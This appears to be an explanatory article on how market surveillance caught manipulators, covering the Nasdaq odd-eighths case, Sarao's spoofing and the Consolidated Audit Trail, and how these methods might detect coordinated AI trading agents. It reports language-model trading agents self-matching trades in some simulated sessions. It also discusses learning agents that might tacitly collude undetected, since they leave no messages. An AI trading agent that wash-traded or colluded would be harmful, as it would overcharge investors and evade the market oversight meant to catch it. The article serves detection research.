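# Lessons from market manipulation surveillance for detecting coordinated AI trading agents

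## Order books, manipulation and the agents that now trade

Market surveillance means searching trading records for signs that someone has distorted a price or faked activity. Exchanges, brokers and public regulators do this mostly with software that scans orders and trades and flags suspicious patterns for human analysts. Past cases involve dealers who kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, and traders who posted orders they never meant to have filled.

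Market surveillance methods were designed to catch people. A manipulator had a plan and often left messages about it, and investigators could look for both once they had used trading data to identify a suspect. Some traders are now programs that learn from results or consult a large language model for each decision. Several such programs might settle into tacit coordination, keeping to a jointly profitable pattern without communicating or agreeing. Whether existing methods can detect this depends on how much investigators can infer from the trading data alone.

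### The limit order book

Most stock and futures exchanges run a limit order book, which is a list of unfilled buy and sell orders ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Here is an invented order book for a stock that trades near $30.

| Shares buyers want | Price | Shares sellers offer |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | $30.03 | 400 |
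| | $30.02 | 500 |
| | $30.01 | 300 |
| 400 | $30.00 | |
| 500 | $29.99 | |
| 300 | $29.98 | |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $30.00, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller will take, here $30.01. The spread is the one-cent gap between them. The midpoint, $30.005, is halfway between the two and is a common measure of the current price. Depth is the number of shares in waiting orders, such as 400 at the best bid or 1,200 across all three buying prices.

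Suppose a trader wants 500 shares at once and sends a market order, which accepts whatever prices are available in the book. The order buys all 300 shares offered at $30.01 and another 200 at $30.02, for an average of $30.014, and the best ask is now $30.02. If two sellers had been offering shares at $30.01, the one who placed their order earlier would have sold first.

Prices can also change without a trade. If the buyers at $30.00 cancel, the best bid drops to $29.99. Cancelling is routine for market makers, firms that post both buy and sell orders and earn the spread. Whenever news changes what a stock is worth, they have to replace their quotes before faster traders trade against the old prices. A high number of cancellations is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

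### Why imbalance moves prices

Order-book imbalance compares the two sides of the book:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

B is the quantity waiting to buy and A is the quantity waiting to sell. The measure I runs from −1, when only sellers are waiting, to +1, when only buyers are. It is zero in the table. After the 500-share purchase, A falls to 700 and I rises to 500/1,900, or 0.26.

The order book affects prices both mechanically and through what traders infer from it. When few shares are offered for sale, a modest run of purchases uses up the best ask and the price rises. Traders who see a long queue of buyers also expect more buying, so they raise their own bids or hold back their sales.

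Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *TradeGauntlet* while building a simulator to test compliance controls on trading agents. Using Nasdaq data from 21 June 2012, they regressed the change in the midpoint over the next second on the imbalance, I, across the best three prices on each side. For Microsoft and Intel, which traded near $30 and $27 with a usual spread of one cent, moving I from 0 to 1 was associated with a rise in the midpoint of 0.48 half-spreads for Microsoft and 0.35 for Intel. For Apple, Amazon and Google, which cost hundreds of dollars a share and had wider spreads, the figure never exceeded 0.032.

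An extra 1,200 shares bid at $29.99 in the invented book would raise I from 0 to 0.33. With Microsoft's slope, the midpoint would then rise by an average of about 0.08 of a cent in the next second, or $8 on 10,000 shares. A trader would have to repeat such small gains many times to make a living from them, which would create a pattern that surveillance could look for.

A regression cannot show whether the waiting orders pushed the price or arrived ahead of news that did. Nandi and colleagues therefore also placed visible orders in ABIDES, a separate simulated market in which nobody had programmed a response to imbalance. When the orders were close to the best price, the midpoint moved in their direction by 0.06 to 0.11 half-spreads after one second and by 0.34 to 0.53 after five. At least in that market, the orders moved the price before anyone had traded against them.

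### The offences and who pays for them

Spoofers exploit this by placing orders that they intend to cancel before execution, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices on the same side of the book. The immediate victims are traders who react to these orders and so buy too high or sell too low. Other investors are harmed later, because market makers who cannot trust the book post smaller quantities and wider spreads. Under United States law, spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing the order, so if two traders have the same cancellation record, one may have broken the law and the other may not.

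Wash trading is trading with oneself or a partner to create volume without any real change of ownership. It cheats people who read volume as a sign of genuine interest and anyone who pays rewards for volume. A self-match is a trade in which the same account or owner is both buyer and seller. It can be a deliberate wash trade or an accident, such as when two strategies at one fund trade with each other. An accidental self-match does less harm, but it still inflates the reported volume and looks the same as a deliberate one in the trading record.

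Collusion is an agreement between traders who ought to compete, for example to keep the spread wide or not to undercut one another. Their customers pay a little more on every trade and have no competing price that would reveal the overcharge. Tacit coordination, in which traders coordinate without an agreement, can cost customers just as much but is harder to pursue because competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement.

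These practices leave quite different traces. An investigator can identify a self-match from a single trade if the record identifies the owners. Identifying spoofing requires a sequence of orders and a judgement about their purpose. Collusion may be visible only through an absence, such as when no dealer quotes prices that competing dealers would normally quote.

### Who watches the market

The broker is closest to the trader. It knows the customer's identity, sees every order the customer sends through it, and can reject an order before it reaches the market, using a check called a pre-trade gate. It cannot see what the same customer does through another broker.

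An exchange sees every broker's orders in its own book, but it often knows only which member firm sent an order, not which customer placed it. It also cannot directly see orders on other exchanges. These gaps make it harder to detect linked accounts, which look separate but share an owner, a controller or a plan. When a scheme is split between two brokers, each half can look harmless to the broker handling it.

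Regulators can combine these records and compel people to supply more. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock market and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body under SEC supervision, regulates brokers and does much of the surveillance across exchanges. All three depend on the audit trail, a time-stamped record of every order, change, cancellation and trade that identifies the party behind each one.

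Many cases begin with an alert, which a surveillance system raises when trading fits a suspicious pattern and needs review. For example, one rule that Nandi and colleagues wrote for their simulator raises an alert when a trader posts an order at least three times as large as the usual quantity at the best prices, trades on the opposite side while that order waits, and then cancels it within three minutes with almost none of it filled. They add that such patterns do not measure intent and are not a complete legal test.

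An analyst then replays the order book around the alert, checks the news and the trader's habits, and closes the alert if an ordinary explanation fits. Otherwise, the analyst asks who controlled the account, which strategy was running, and whether the pattern recurred on other days. European Union rules require brokers and trading venues to report reasonable suspicions to the national regulator. An American exchange can discipline its own members or refer the case to the SEC or the CFTC, whose investigators can demand messages, source code and testimony. If the trader is human, this evidence can settle questions of intent that the order record leaves open.

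### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector works: the detection rate, which is the share of manipulative activity it flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate activity it flags. A stricter threshold usually lowers both, so it is hard to judge a detector from either one alone.

Manipulation is rare compared with honest trading, so even a good detector with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 account-days involve manipulation, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 manipulative days and 999 honest ones, so only about one alert in twelve is genuine.

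False alarms also affect some traders more than others. In one test by Nandi and colleagues, a detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 simulated manipulative sessions, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. Researchers can count detections and false alarms in a simulation because they know which sessions are manipulative, whereas nobody has a complete list for a real market. They can use prosecuted cases instead, but these include only manipulation that somebody already caught.

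If a gate rejects every order that would trade against the customer's own waiting order, a self-match detector has nothing to flag. The absence of alerts is then weak evidence of how the trader behaves.

### Three kinds of automated trader

Fixed-rule algorithms have handled much of the order flow in stocks and futures for years. A programmer writes a rule, such as "buy 100 shares each minute until the order is complete", and the program follows it until someone changes the code.

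A reinforcement-learning agent finds its own rule by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward such as profit, and shifting towards the actions that earned more. Q-learning, a simple variety of reinforcement learning, keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. Reinforcement-learning agents are the clearest example of learning agents, which are trading programs that change their own strategies in response to results. Trading firms seldom disclose which of their live systems learn this way, so outsiders have little basis for counting them.

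In a language-model agent, a large language model reads the market state and chooses the orders. Nandi and colleagues ran two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as agents of this kind. Every 60 seconds in a 12-minute session, the model received the order book, its open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejected order, and it replied with new orders in a fixed format. If the software could not read the reply, the agent did nothing that minute. The model itself stays the same during the session, but its choices can change because each new prompt includes the results of its earlier orders.

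Both models were given legitimate trading tasks, and neither was told to manipulate the market. Neither set off an alert when asked to buy 40 lots cheaply. As a market maker with no gate in place, Sonnet set off alerts by trading with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. With one sentence about proper conduct added to the prompt, it did so in 2 of 30. Haiku did so in 3 of 240. The Sonnet samples are small and the market is artificial.

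An investigator would look for a plan in a different place for each kind of trader. A fixed rule is written in readable code, while a reinforcement-learning agent's strategy is encoded in learned numerical parameters. A language-model agent leaves text, including the customer's instructions. Those instructions are good evidence of what the customer wanted but weaker evidence of why the model chose a particular order.

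### How far agents trade in late 2026

Ordinary investors gained access to AI trading agents before most professionals wanted it. On 27 May 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account that holds only the money they move into it. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link a language model to outside tools. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) said its support team could review what customers asked an agent to do and what the agent did, but that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. An early version of Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* listed tools for reading quotes and for placing and cancelling orders, and limited agents to buying shares and selling those they held. Finder, a consumer finance site, reports that agents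 can now also trade options and crypto.

A version for people with no technical skill followed in the autumn. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, built into its app and "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. According to 金融界's Chinese translation of the 27 October earnings call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), the feature was working in the app by then, though chief executive Vlad Tenev called it early-stage.

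In September, Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with agentic accounts, about one in 200 of its customers. It said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, which comes to some 200 uses per account. Roberts described those uses as transactions, but a use can be just a price check. 金融界 reports that in October agentic accounts held more than $250 million, about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. The in-app version also asks the customer to approve each trade by default.

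Roberts notes that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicted in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. Professional traders who spoke to the trade publication Risk.net in November were more sceptical. They said agentic traders were "a long way off" because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026).

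The sums are small so far, but there may be fewer independent decisions than accounts. In the demonstration Roberts watched, a customer chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Roberts raises the possibility of agents conferring and moving into or out of an asset together. Accounts that run on the same model and read the same data could move together without conferring.

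## How a price pattern exposed dealer coordination on Nasdaq, 1994-1999

In the 1920s, groups of American investors formed pools that traded a stock among themselves until the activity drew in the public, then sold at the higher price. Congress responded with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It banned wash sales and also matched orders, in which partners agree in advance to enter buy and sell orders of about the same size, price and time. Both bans apply only to someone who meant to create a misleading appearance of active trading, so investigators have had to prove intent as well as the trading pattern.

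Sixty years later, two finance professors found signs of a different abuse in prices that dealers almost never quoted.

### The missing eighths

Nasdaq in the early 1990s was a dealer market without a central limit order book. Ten to twelve dealers handled a typical larger stock, and each posted a bid and an ask on a shared computer display. The gap between a dealer's bid and ask was the dealer spread. Small customers mostly traded at the best bid and best ask across all dealers, and the gap between those two prices was the inside spread. If one dealer quoted $19½ to $20¼ and another quoted $20 to $20¾, each had a dealer spread of 75 cents, but the inside spread was 25 cents.

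Dealers quoted stocks above $10 in increments of one eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. The odd eighths are ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞. If every dealer avoids them, all quotes are multiples of 25 cents, so the inside spread cannot fall below 25 cents. At that spread, a customer who buys 1,000 shares at the ask pays $62.50 more, relative to the midpoint, than with a 12.5-cent spread.

William Christie of Vanderbilt University and Paul Schultz of Ohio State University examined 1991 data for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994), they reported that odd-eighth quotes were virtually nonexistent for 70 of them, including Apple and Lotus. They compared the Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and company size on the New York and American stock exchanges. Eisenbeiss (2002) reproduces the charts for the comparison stocks.

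Christie and Schultz based their argument for coordination on how competing dealers would behave. A dealer who needs shares can outbid the others by an eighth, and with ten or more dealers revising their quotes through the day, somebody should do this often. Under one existing theory, traders round prices to shorten haggling, which would make odd eighths less common. Christie and Schultz found that neither this theory, nor trading activity, nor the other usual influences on spreads could explain why odd eighths were almost completely absent.

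Dealers could also have easily policed the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes, because they could all see one as soon as it appeared. The rare odd-eighth quotes typically lasted less than two minutes, according to *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The professors told the newspaper that they had no conclusive proof of collusion. They had run what economists now call a collusion screen, a statistical test for patterns that honest competition would rarely produce. It required only the best published quotes, with no record of who had posted them.

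The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran Nasdaq and policed its dealers, already had the data and a reason to investigate. At a committee meeting in June 1990, members described large firms telephoning dealers who narrowed a spread. Seven of the nine members present worked for dealers. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote that the average inside spread had risen from 22.6 to 36.9 cents since early 1989, and that peer pressure discouraged dealers from narrowing it. The SEC later found that senior managers had asked for specific examples, received none and failed to investigate properly. They stopped because no victim had been named, although a simple count of price fractions could have shown them where to look.

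### After the newspapers reported it

The *Los Angeles Times* published its story on 26 May 1994. The next day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and the average spread in those stocks fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). The same happened in Apple on the next trading day. Virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together.

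A Nasdaq rule may explain part of that unison. It capped each dealer's spread at 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in the stock. Once three dealers had cut theirs to 50 cents, the rest had to cut theirs to 62.5 cents or less. The dealers had also been under pressure from more than the newspaper story. On 24 May, about a hundred traders had met at the offices of the dealer Bear Stearns, where NASD officers urged them to narrow spreads and showed slides naming several of the same stocks. The trader who first narrowed the spread on Apple testified that he did so because of that meeting. Traders at the firm that first narrowed the spread on Microsoft gave a recent stock split as their reason.

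Change came more slowly elsewhere. In *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Department of Justice reported that the average inside spread of 224 of the most heavily traded Nasdaq stocks fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996. The share of these stocks in which dealers avoided odd eighths at least 99% of the time fell from nearly 70% to about 15%. Other market conditions could have changed over two years, so the slow decline is weaker evidence of earlier coordination than the overnight one.

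### What investigators heard on the tapes

The Justice Department opened its investigation in the summer of 1994, and the SEC announced its own that November. Fourteen dealer firms, including some of the largest, routinely recorded all their traders' calls to settle disputes over trades. Justice Department staff listened to about 4,500 hours of such recordings and took more than 225 depositions.

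Traders described a convention in which a dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more quoted only in even eighths and moved quotes by at least a quarter. To use odd eighths, a dealer first had to cut that spread below 75 cents, which increased the risk of having to make an unwanted trade. The SEC checked this account against more than 18 million quote updates. It found that dealers used odd eighths less than 5% of the time in stocks with the wider dealer spreads, and used odd and even eighths about equally in the others.

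Dealers in the same stock mixed spreads of 62.5 and 75 cents less than 0.8% of the time, which was an even more specific sign of coordination. Nasdaq's rules allowed that combination, but it would have left unclear which half of the convention applied.

The tapes showed how dealers enforced the convention. One trader complained to another firm about one of its traders: "He's trading it in eighths and he's embarrassing your firm." Some dealers refused to trade with repeat offenders, or passed over their better quotes for worse prices elsewhere. In another call, a trader's assistant explained that traders who wanted to offer at ⅞ would hold back to "keep that P&L [profit and loss] nice and lofty".

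Investigators also learned of conduct that counting price fractions could not have revealed. Dealers asked competitors to move their quotes to create a false impression of interest in a stock. In one call, a trader who held shares in Parametric Technology and wanted the price to rise asked a competitor to raise its bid, and the competitor agreed. Other dealers agreed to delay reporting trades.

Even with the tapes, the Justice Department found no express agreement behind the convention, and no witness could say how it had begun. Traders testified that senior colleagues had taught it to them as professional conduct. The department argued that the convention had nevertheless become a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", which is enough for an illegal agreement under American antitrust law. It treated the matching quotes as "some--but not conclusive" evidence, and also relied on the pressure,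 the sacrifice of individual advantage and the change in behaviour after the publicity.

It also compared Nasdaq with Instinet, an anonymous electronic market open to dealers and institutions but not to ordinary investors. In ten of the largest stocks for which dealers avoided odd eighths on Nasdaq, the same dealers used them 40% to 50% of the time on Instinet. They were evidently willing to trade at those prices when competitors could not see who was quoting and ordinary customers could not demand the same price.

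### Innocent explanations

Some economists thought the wide spreads reflected higher costs. Nasdaq companies tended to be smaller, younger and more volatile than those on the New York Stock Exchange, and dealers working with a wide spread might round to quarters. Barclay (1997) tested this in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, using 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American exchange between 1983 and 1992. He measured the effective half-spread, the distance between the price a trader paid or received and the midpoint between the bid and ask quotes.

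| Quotes while on Nasdaq | Stocks | Average before move | Average after move |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost no odd eighths | 239 | 25 cents | 7 cents |
| Both odd and even eighths | 233 | 11 cents | 7 cents |

If the first group had been more expensive to trade, its spreads should have stayed wider after the move. The second group is also a check on differences between the exchanges, because its stocks made the same move but their spreads fell far less. Barclay was a paid consultant to investors suing the dealers.

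*The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) identified 67 stocks whose dealers had begun using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers had stopped. The switch often took a single day and coincided with large changes in spreads, although the cost of dealing in a stock seldom changes that fast.

Dealers also blamed the wide spreads on Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, which let fast traders trade at a dealer's quotes before the dealer could update them. New rules in January 1994 cut a dealer's exposure from 5,000 shares to 1,000, but spreads did not narrow in the following months.

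A more plausible explanation is preference trading, in which a broker sends orders to a chosen dealer, who matches the best price quoted by anyone. A dealer who improves the quote therefore wins few new orders and earns less on existing ones. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that this could account for the pattern without collusion. The theoretical model by Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, also implies that competition need not push dealers' spreads down to cost when prices move in fixed steps.

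Preference trading also weakens the Instinet comparison, because a dealer could offer a better price there without having to give it to customers on Nasdaq. Even a dealer acting alone might have kept odd eighths for Instinet. But preference trading does not explain why dealers phoned competitors to complain about narrower spreads, or refused to trade with them. Investigators needed the recordings to tell whether dealers simply had little reason to compete or were punishing those who did.

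George Benston, an economist whom the NASD had once engaged to review the original research, still disputed that the dealers had succeeded in raising spreads. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) extended Barclay's comparison to 1,044 stocks. Benston removed the stocks with the narrowest spreads, which had almost no room to fall, and a few with very wide spreads. Among the remaining stocks that moved before the publicity, effective spreads as a percentage of price fell more for those that had been quoted in both odd and even eighths.

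If competition pushes spreads down to an eighth, removing the stocks with the narrowest spreads takes the best available picture of competition out of the comparison. Benston's stronger point is that the government reports never gave the proportion of taped calls that were incriminating. The Justice Department acknowledged that evidence of enforcement varied greatly from firm to firm.

### Settlements and new rules

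In July 1996, 24 dealer firms settled the Justice Department's civil case without admitting wrongdoing. The order banned them from agreeing on quotes or harassing anyone who narrowed a spread. It also required each firm to record and review 3.5% of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week, without telling traders when. The department expected this to produce 35,000 to 40,000 hours of recordings a year and occupy about 30 full-time staff.

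Investors' lawsuits ended in a $1.027 billion settlement, with payments to about 1.25 million claimants, according to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000). In January 1999, the SEC (1999) fined 28 firms more than $26 million in total and suspended 51 people, mostly for their conduct as Nasdaq dealers.

The SEC's order-handling rules, which took effect in stages from 20 January 1997, required Nasdaq to include in its public best quotes any better price a dealer posted on an electronic network such as Instinet. Dealers also had to display customers' limit orders that improved on their own prices, so an investor could narrow the spread without a dealer's consent.

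Publicity and lawsuits had already narrowed spreads before these rules arrived, but they had not ended the convention. The SEC found that about 68% of the larger Nasdaq stocks still fitted it in July 1995, down from over 80%. The new rules made it harder for dealers to keep their better prices private. *Tick Size, Spreads, and Liquidity* (Bessembinder, 2000) found that spreads were also two to four cents narrower when stocks near $10 traded in smaller price steps, with the largest reductions where dealers had avoided odd eighths.

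### If there had been no calls to record

A price-based screen would still work, but the dealers' convention happened to leave an unusually clear trace. Learning agents that kept a spread at three cents instead of one might use every available price, so an investigator would need another way to estimate the competitive spread. One option is Barclay's method of comparing a stock's spreads before and after it moves to another market. Researchers have also since developed tests for coordination that don't require evidence of messages.

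Proving coordination would be the greatest difficulty. An audit trail could still show dealers passing over a competitor's better price, but not the complaint that explained why. Under the 1996 order, nobody could find a violation "based solely on parallel conduct", and agents that had merely learned to match one another's quotes would leave little evidence of anything else.

Market rules can work without proof of an agreement, because a regulator can require dealers to publish their better prices whatever their reason for hiding them. But a rule that works on human dealers may not work on trading programs. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that Nasdaq dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously. Anonymity protected them from angry calls and refusals to trade, because other dealers couldn't tell who had narrowed the spread. A learning agent could respond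 to a lower price without knowing who quoted it, so anonymity might not offer the same protection.

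## The flash crash and the building of audit trails, 2009-2026

The Nasdaq case also led to better records for regulators. A 1996 settlement with the SEC required the NASD to build an audit trail of orders and trades in Nasdaq stocks, and a similar settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build one too. Combining such records to follow trading across markets was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Neither system covered futures. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) kept its own records of futures orders, and a trader in London spent years distorting prices on that exchange.

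### A program built to cancel

Navinder Sarao was the owner and only employee of Nav Sarao Futures. He traded the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In June 2009 he emailed his broker for help programming a "cancel if close function", which would withdraw an order if the market came near it. The maker of his trading software then adapted the software for him.

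The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) described Sarao's software as a layering program. The program placed four to six very large sell orders above the best ask, moved them with the market to keep them from being filled, and then cancelled them. Other traders saw a long queue of sellers, and the price tended to fall. When Sarao switched the program off, the price usually recovered, and he traded to profit from both movements.

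The CFTC picked out 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014 and compared the program's orders with everyone else's.

| On the 12 example days | Sarao's program | Other traders |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Average contracts per order | 504 | 7 |
| Average changes per order | 161 | Fewer than 1 |
| Large orders cancelled with nothing filled | Over 99% | Under 49% |

His orders often made up about 20% of all active sell orders, and sometimes as much as 40%. On those days, his changes to sell orders had more than one and a half times the volume of everyone else's combined, so ranking traders by this measure would have put him first.

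The CFTC put Sarao's profit from trading the contract at about $40 million over five years, including $6.4 million on the 12 example days. Some of that profit may have come from ordinary trading. A court later ordered him to give up $12.9 million in gains and pay a penalty of twice that amount, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

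### The warnings and the crash

According to the Justice Department's criminal complaint, CME questioned Sarao before the crash about orders he had entered and cancelled. On 6 May 2010 the exchange reminded him that it expected traders to enter orders in good faith. Later that month he told his broker that he had rebuffed the exchange.

The flash crash happened on the day of that reminder. Sarao's program ran for more than four hours, including an unbroken stretch from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. Chicago time. At 1:41 p.m. the E-mini began to plunge, losing 3% in about three minutes and another 1.7% in 15 seconds. The main American stock indices fell by 5% to 6%, and some individual shares fell much further. Within minutes, prices had almost fully recovered.

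Staff of the CFTC and the SEC published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010. The report focused on an investment firm that had used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It did not identify Sarao's trading.

A list of completed trades would have made Sarao look like a busy day trader. He traded 62,077 contracts during the program's long run, and he usually ended the day holding none. The evidence of spoofing was in the orders that did not trade. The program changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day, but only 81 contracts were filled.

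### The outsider who replayed the order book

The lead came from an independent trader in Chicago, whose story the journalist Liam Vaughan tells in *Flash Crash* (2020). While replaying order-book data from the day of the crash, the trader noticed large blocks of sell orders that moved in step with the price. CME's public data combines all the orders at each price and gives no names, so the trader couldn't tell who was behind the pattern. The CFTC received the trader's analysis as a whistleblower's tip and could identify who had placed the orders.

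In 2010 Congress had given outsiders a financial reason to do this kind of work by letting the CFTC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The two professors who exposed the Nasdaq dealers had also worked from published data. In both cases, the organisation that ran the market had more detailed records and an earlier warning.

An employee can explain what a trading program was for, which an outsider can only infer from the orders. But a tip still depends on somebody recognising misconduct. If several learning agents settle into a profitable pattern that nobody asked for, the engineers who built them may not know there is anything to report. An outsider with good market data might then be more likely than an insider to notice the pattern.

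The Justice Department filed its criminal complaint against Sarao on 11 February 2015, and the CFTC filed its civil case under seal on 17 April. British police arrested him at home in London four days later, and the CFTC (2015) announced the arrest when it made its case public. He had traded the E-mini as recently as 6 April, almost five years after the crash. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In the civil case he admitted the CFTC's allegations and accepted a permanent trading ban.

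### How much Sarao contributed to the crash

The CFTC's argument rests on order-book imbalance. By early afternoon the program was offering 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million, and during its long stretch of activity its orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance. In preliminary findings in 2010, the CFTC and the SEC had already concluded that a large imbalance contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb trades without large price changes. That loss contributed directly to the crash.

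Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) argued in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, because market conditions that day and the way one large sell order was executed were enough to explain it.

The timing is also evidence against a simple causal link between Sarao's orders and the crash. He cancelled the program's orders at 1:40 p.m., a minute before the plunge, and by the CFTC's own account prices usually rose when he did so. However, he kept placing and cancelling other large sell orders by hand until 1:45 p.m. He also used the program on at least 442 days, and a crash of this kind happened on only one of them.

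The CFTC's figures allow a rough estimate of how much his orders changed the order book. At 1:40 p.m. his 3,600 contracts nearly equaled the entire buy side. If they were also 20% to 29% of the sell side, the imbalance measure I was between −0.67 and −0.55. Without them it would have been between −0.60 and −0.42, so sell orders would still have far exceeded buy orders. The estimate ignores anyone who sold or withdrew a bid because of his orders, which is the effect the CFTC was most concerned about.

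Sarao probably made a fragile market more lopsided. The evidence does not establish that the crash would have been avoided without him, and he did not admit that it would have been.

### Why it took five years

Each of Sarao's brokers saw only part of his trading. He used four between April 2010 and April 2015. He used two of them for about three months or less each, so those two had little history to compare his orders with.

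CME could see all of Sarao's E-mini orders because the contract trades nowhere else. He had been a CME member since May 2008, so he could not hide from the exchange by changing brokers. The CFTC could ask for CME's order data, but someone first had to decide that cancelled orders were worth studying.

A lack of data therefore explains little of the delay. The official investigators were trying to explain one afternoon, and they had found a very large seller. Cancellations alone were weak evidence, and the law was less clear until July 2011, when an explicit federal ban on spoofing took effect.

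Sarao had asked by email for orders that would disappear when somebody might trade with them. His request gave investigators evidence of his intent that the order data could not provide. An AI agent that had learned the same behaviour would leave no such request.

### Trader tags and MIDAS

CME already required every electronic order to carry an operator tag (Tag 50) that identifies the person or automated trading team that entered it. The CFTC still needed a reliable way to match trading accounts to the people who own and control them. In 2013 it adopted rules that make brokers report this information for any account that trades 50 or more contracts of one product in a day.

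The SEC introduced a similar tag for stocks and options in 2011. Anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register as a large trader. The SEC issues a number, which the trader has to give to every broker they use. Investigators can then ask brokers for all the trades under that number.

Those requests go through a system called electronic blue sheets, named after the blue paper forms it replaced in the late 1980s. Brokers supply the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, but only for completed trades. The records of a layering scheme would therefore include the small trades but not the large cancelled orders that made them profitable.

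In 2013 the SEC also began using the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which combines the public feed of stock prices with the more detailed feeds that individual exchanges sell. Analysts can use it to study how displayed orders change and disappear across exchanges without asking each firm for records. But the feeds do not identify customers, and the SEC acknowledges that even when the feeds are combined, analysts cannot use them to trace an order from its origin through routing to its execution or cancellation. An analyst using MIDAS might spot a pattern like Sarao's in a stock, but would need another source to identify the trader.

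### How the Consolidated Audit Trail joins orders

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was meant to record orders and the identities of the traders behind them in one place. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. The agency adopted the underlying regulation, Rule 613, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

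Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, and each report carries an order identifier. The CAT's software matches these identifiers from one firm to the next, a method the SEC calls a "daisy chain", and gives all the linked reports a single CAT order number.

In this invented example, the stock is again trading near $30.

| Time | Reporting firm | Event | Chain |
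|:---|:---|:---|:---:|
| 10:00:00.10 | Broker A | Receives an order to sell 5,000 shares at $30.03 | 1 |
| 10:00:00.11 | Broker A | Routes the order to Exchange X | 1 |
| 10:00:00.12 | Exchange X | Accepts the order | 1 |
| 10:00:02.40 | Broker B | Receives an order to buy 300 shares at $30.00 | 2 |
| 10:00:02.41 | Broker B | Routes the order to Exchange Y | 2 |
| 10:00:02.90 | Exchange Y | Executes the purchase | 2 |
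| 10:00:03.20 | Exchange X | Cancels the 5,000-share order | 1 |

Each broker sees only its own half of this, and neither half looks odd. But the CAT also gives each customer a code, the CAT Customer ID, which is the same at every broker. If the two chains lead to the same code, an analyst can see that one customer was offering 5,000 shares while buying 300, though a single episode like this could still be innocent.

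The code identifies a customer rather than the software that made the decision. If two customers use agents that run on the same language model, the CAT treats them as unrelated traders. To see that connection, regulators would need separate identifiers for algorithms and agents.

The CAT also covers only stocks and listed options, so Sarao's E-mini futures orders would not be in it today, even though trading in that contract helped spread the crash to the stock market. An investigator following an agent across the stock and futures markets would have to combine the CAT with futures records.

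### Disputes over privacy, cost and scope

The SEC originally planned for the CAT to hold investors' personal details alongside the orders, which critics saw as a danger in itself. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA, 2025) objects that Congress never authorised the CAT.

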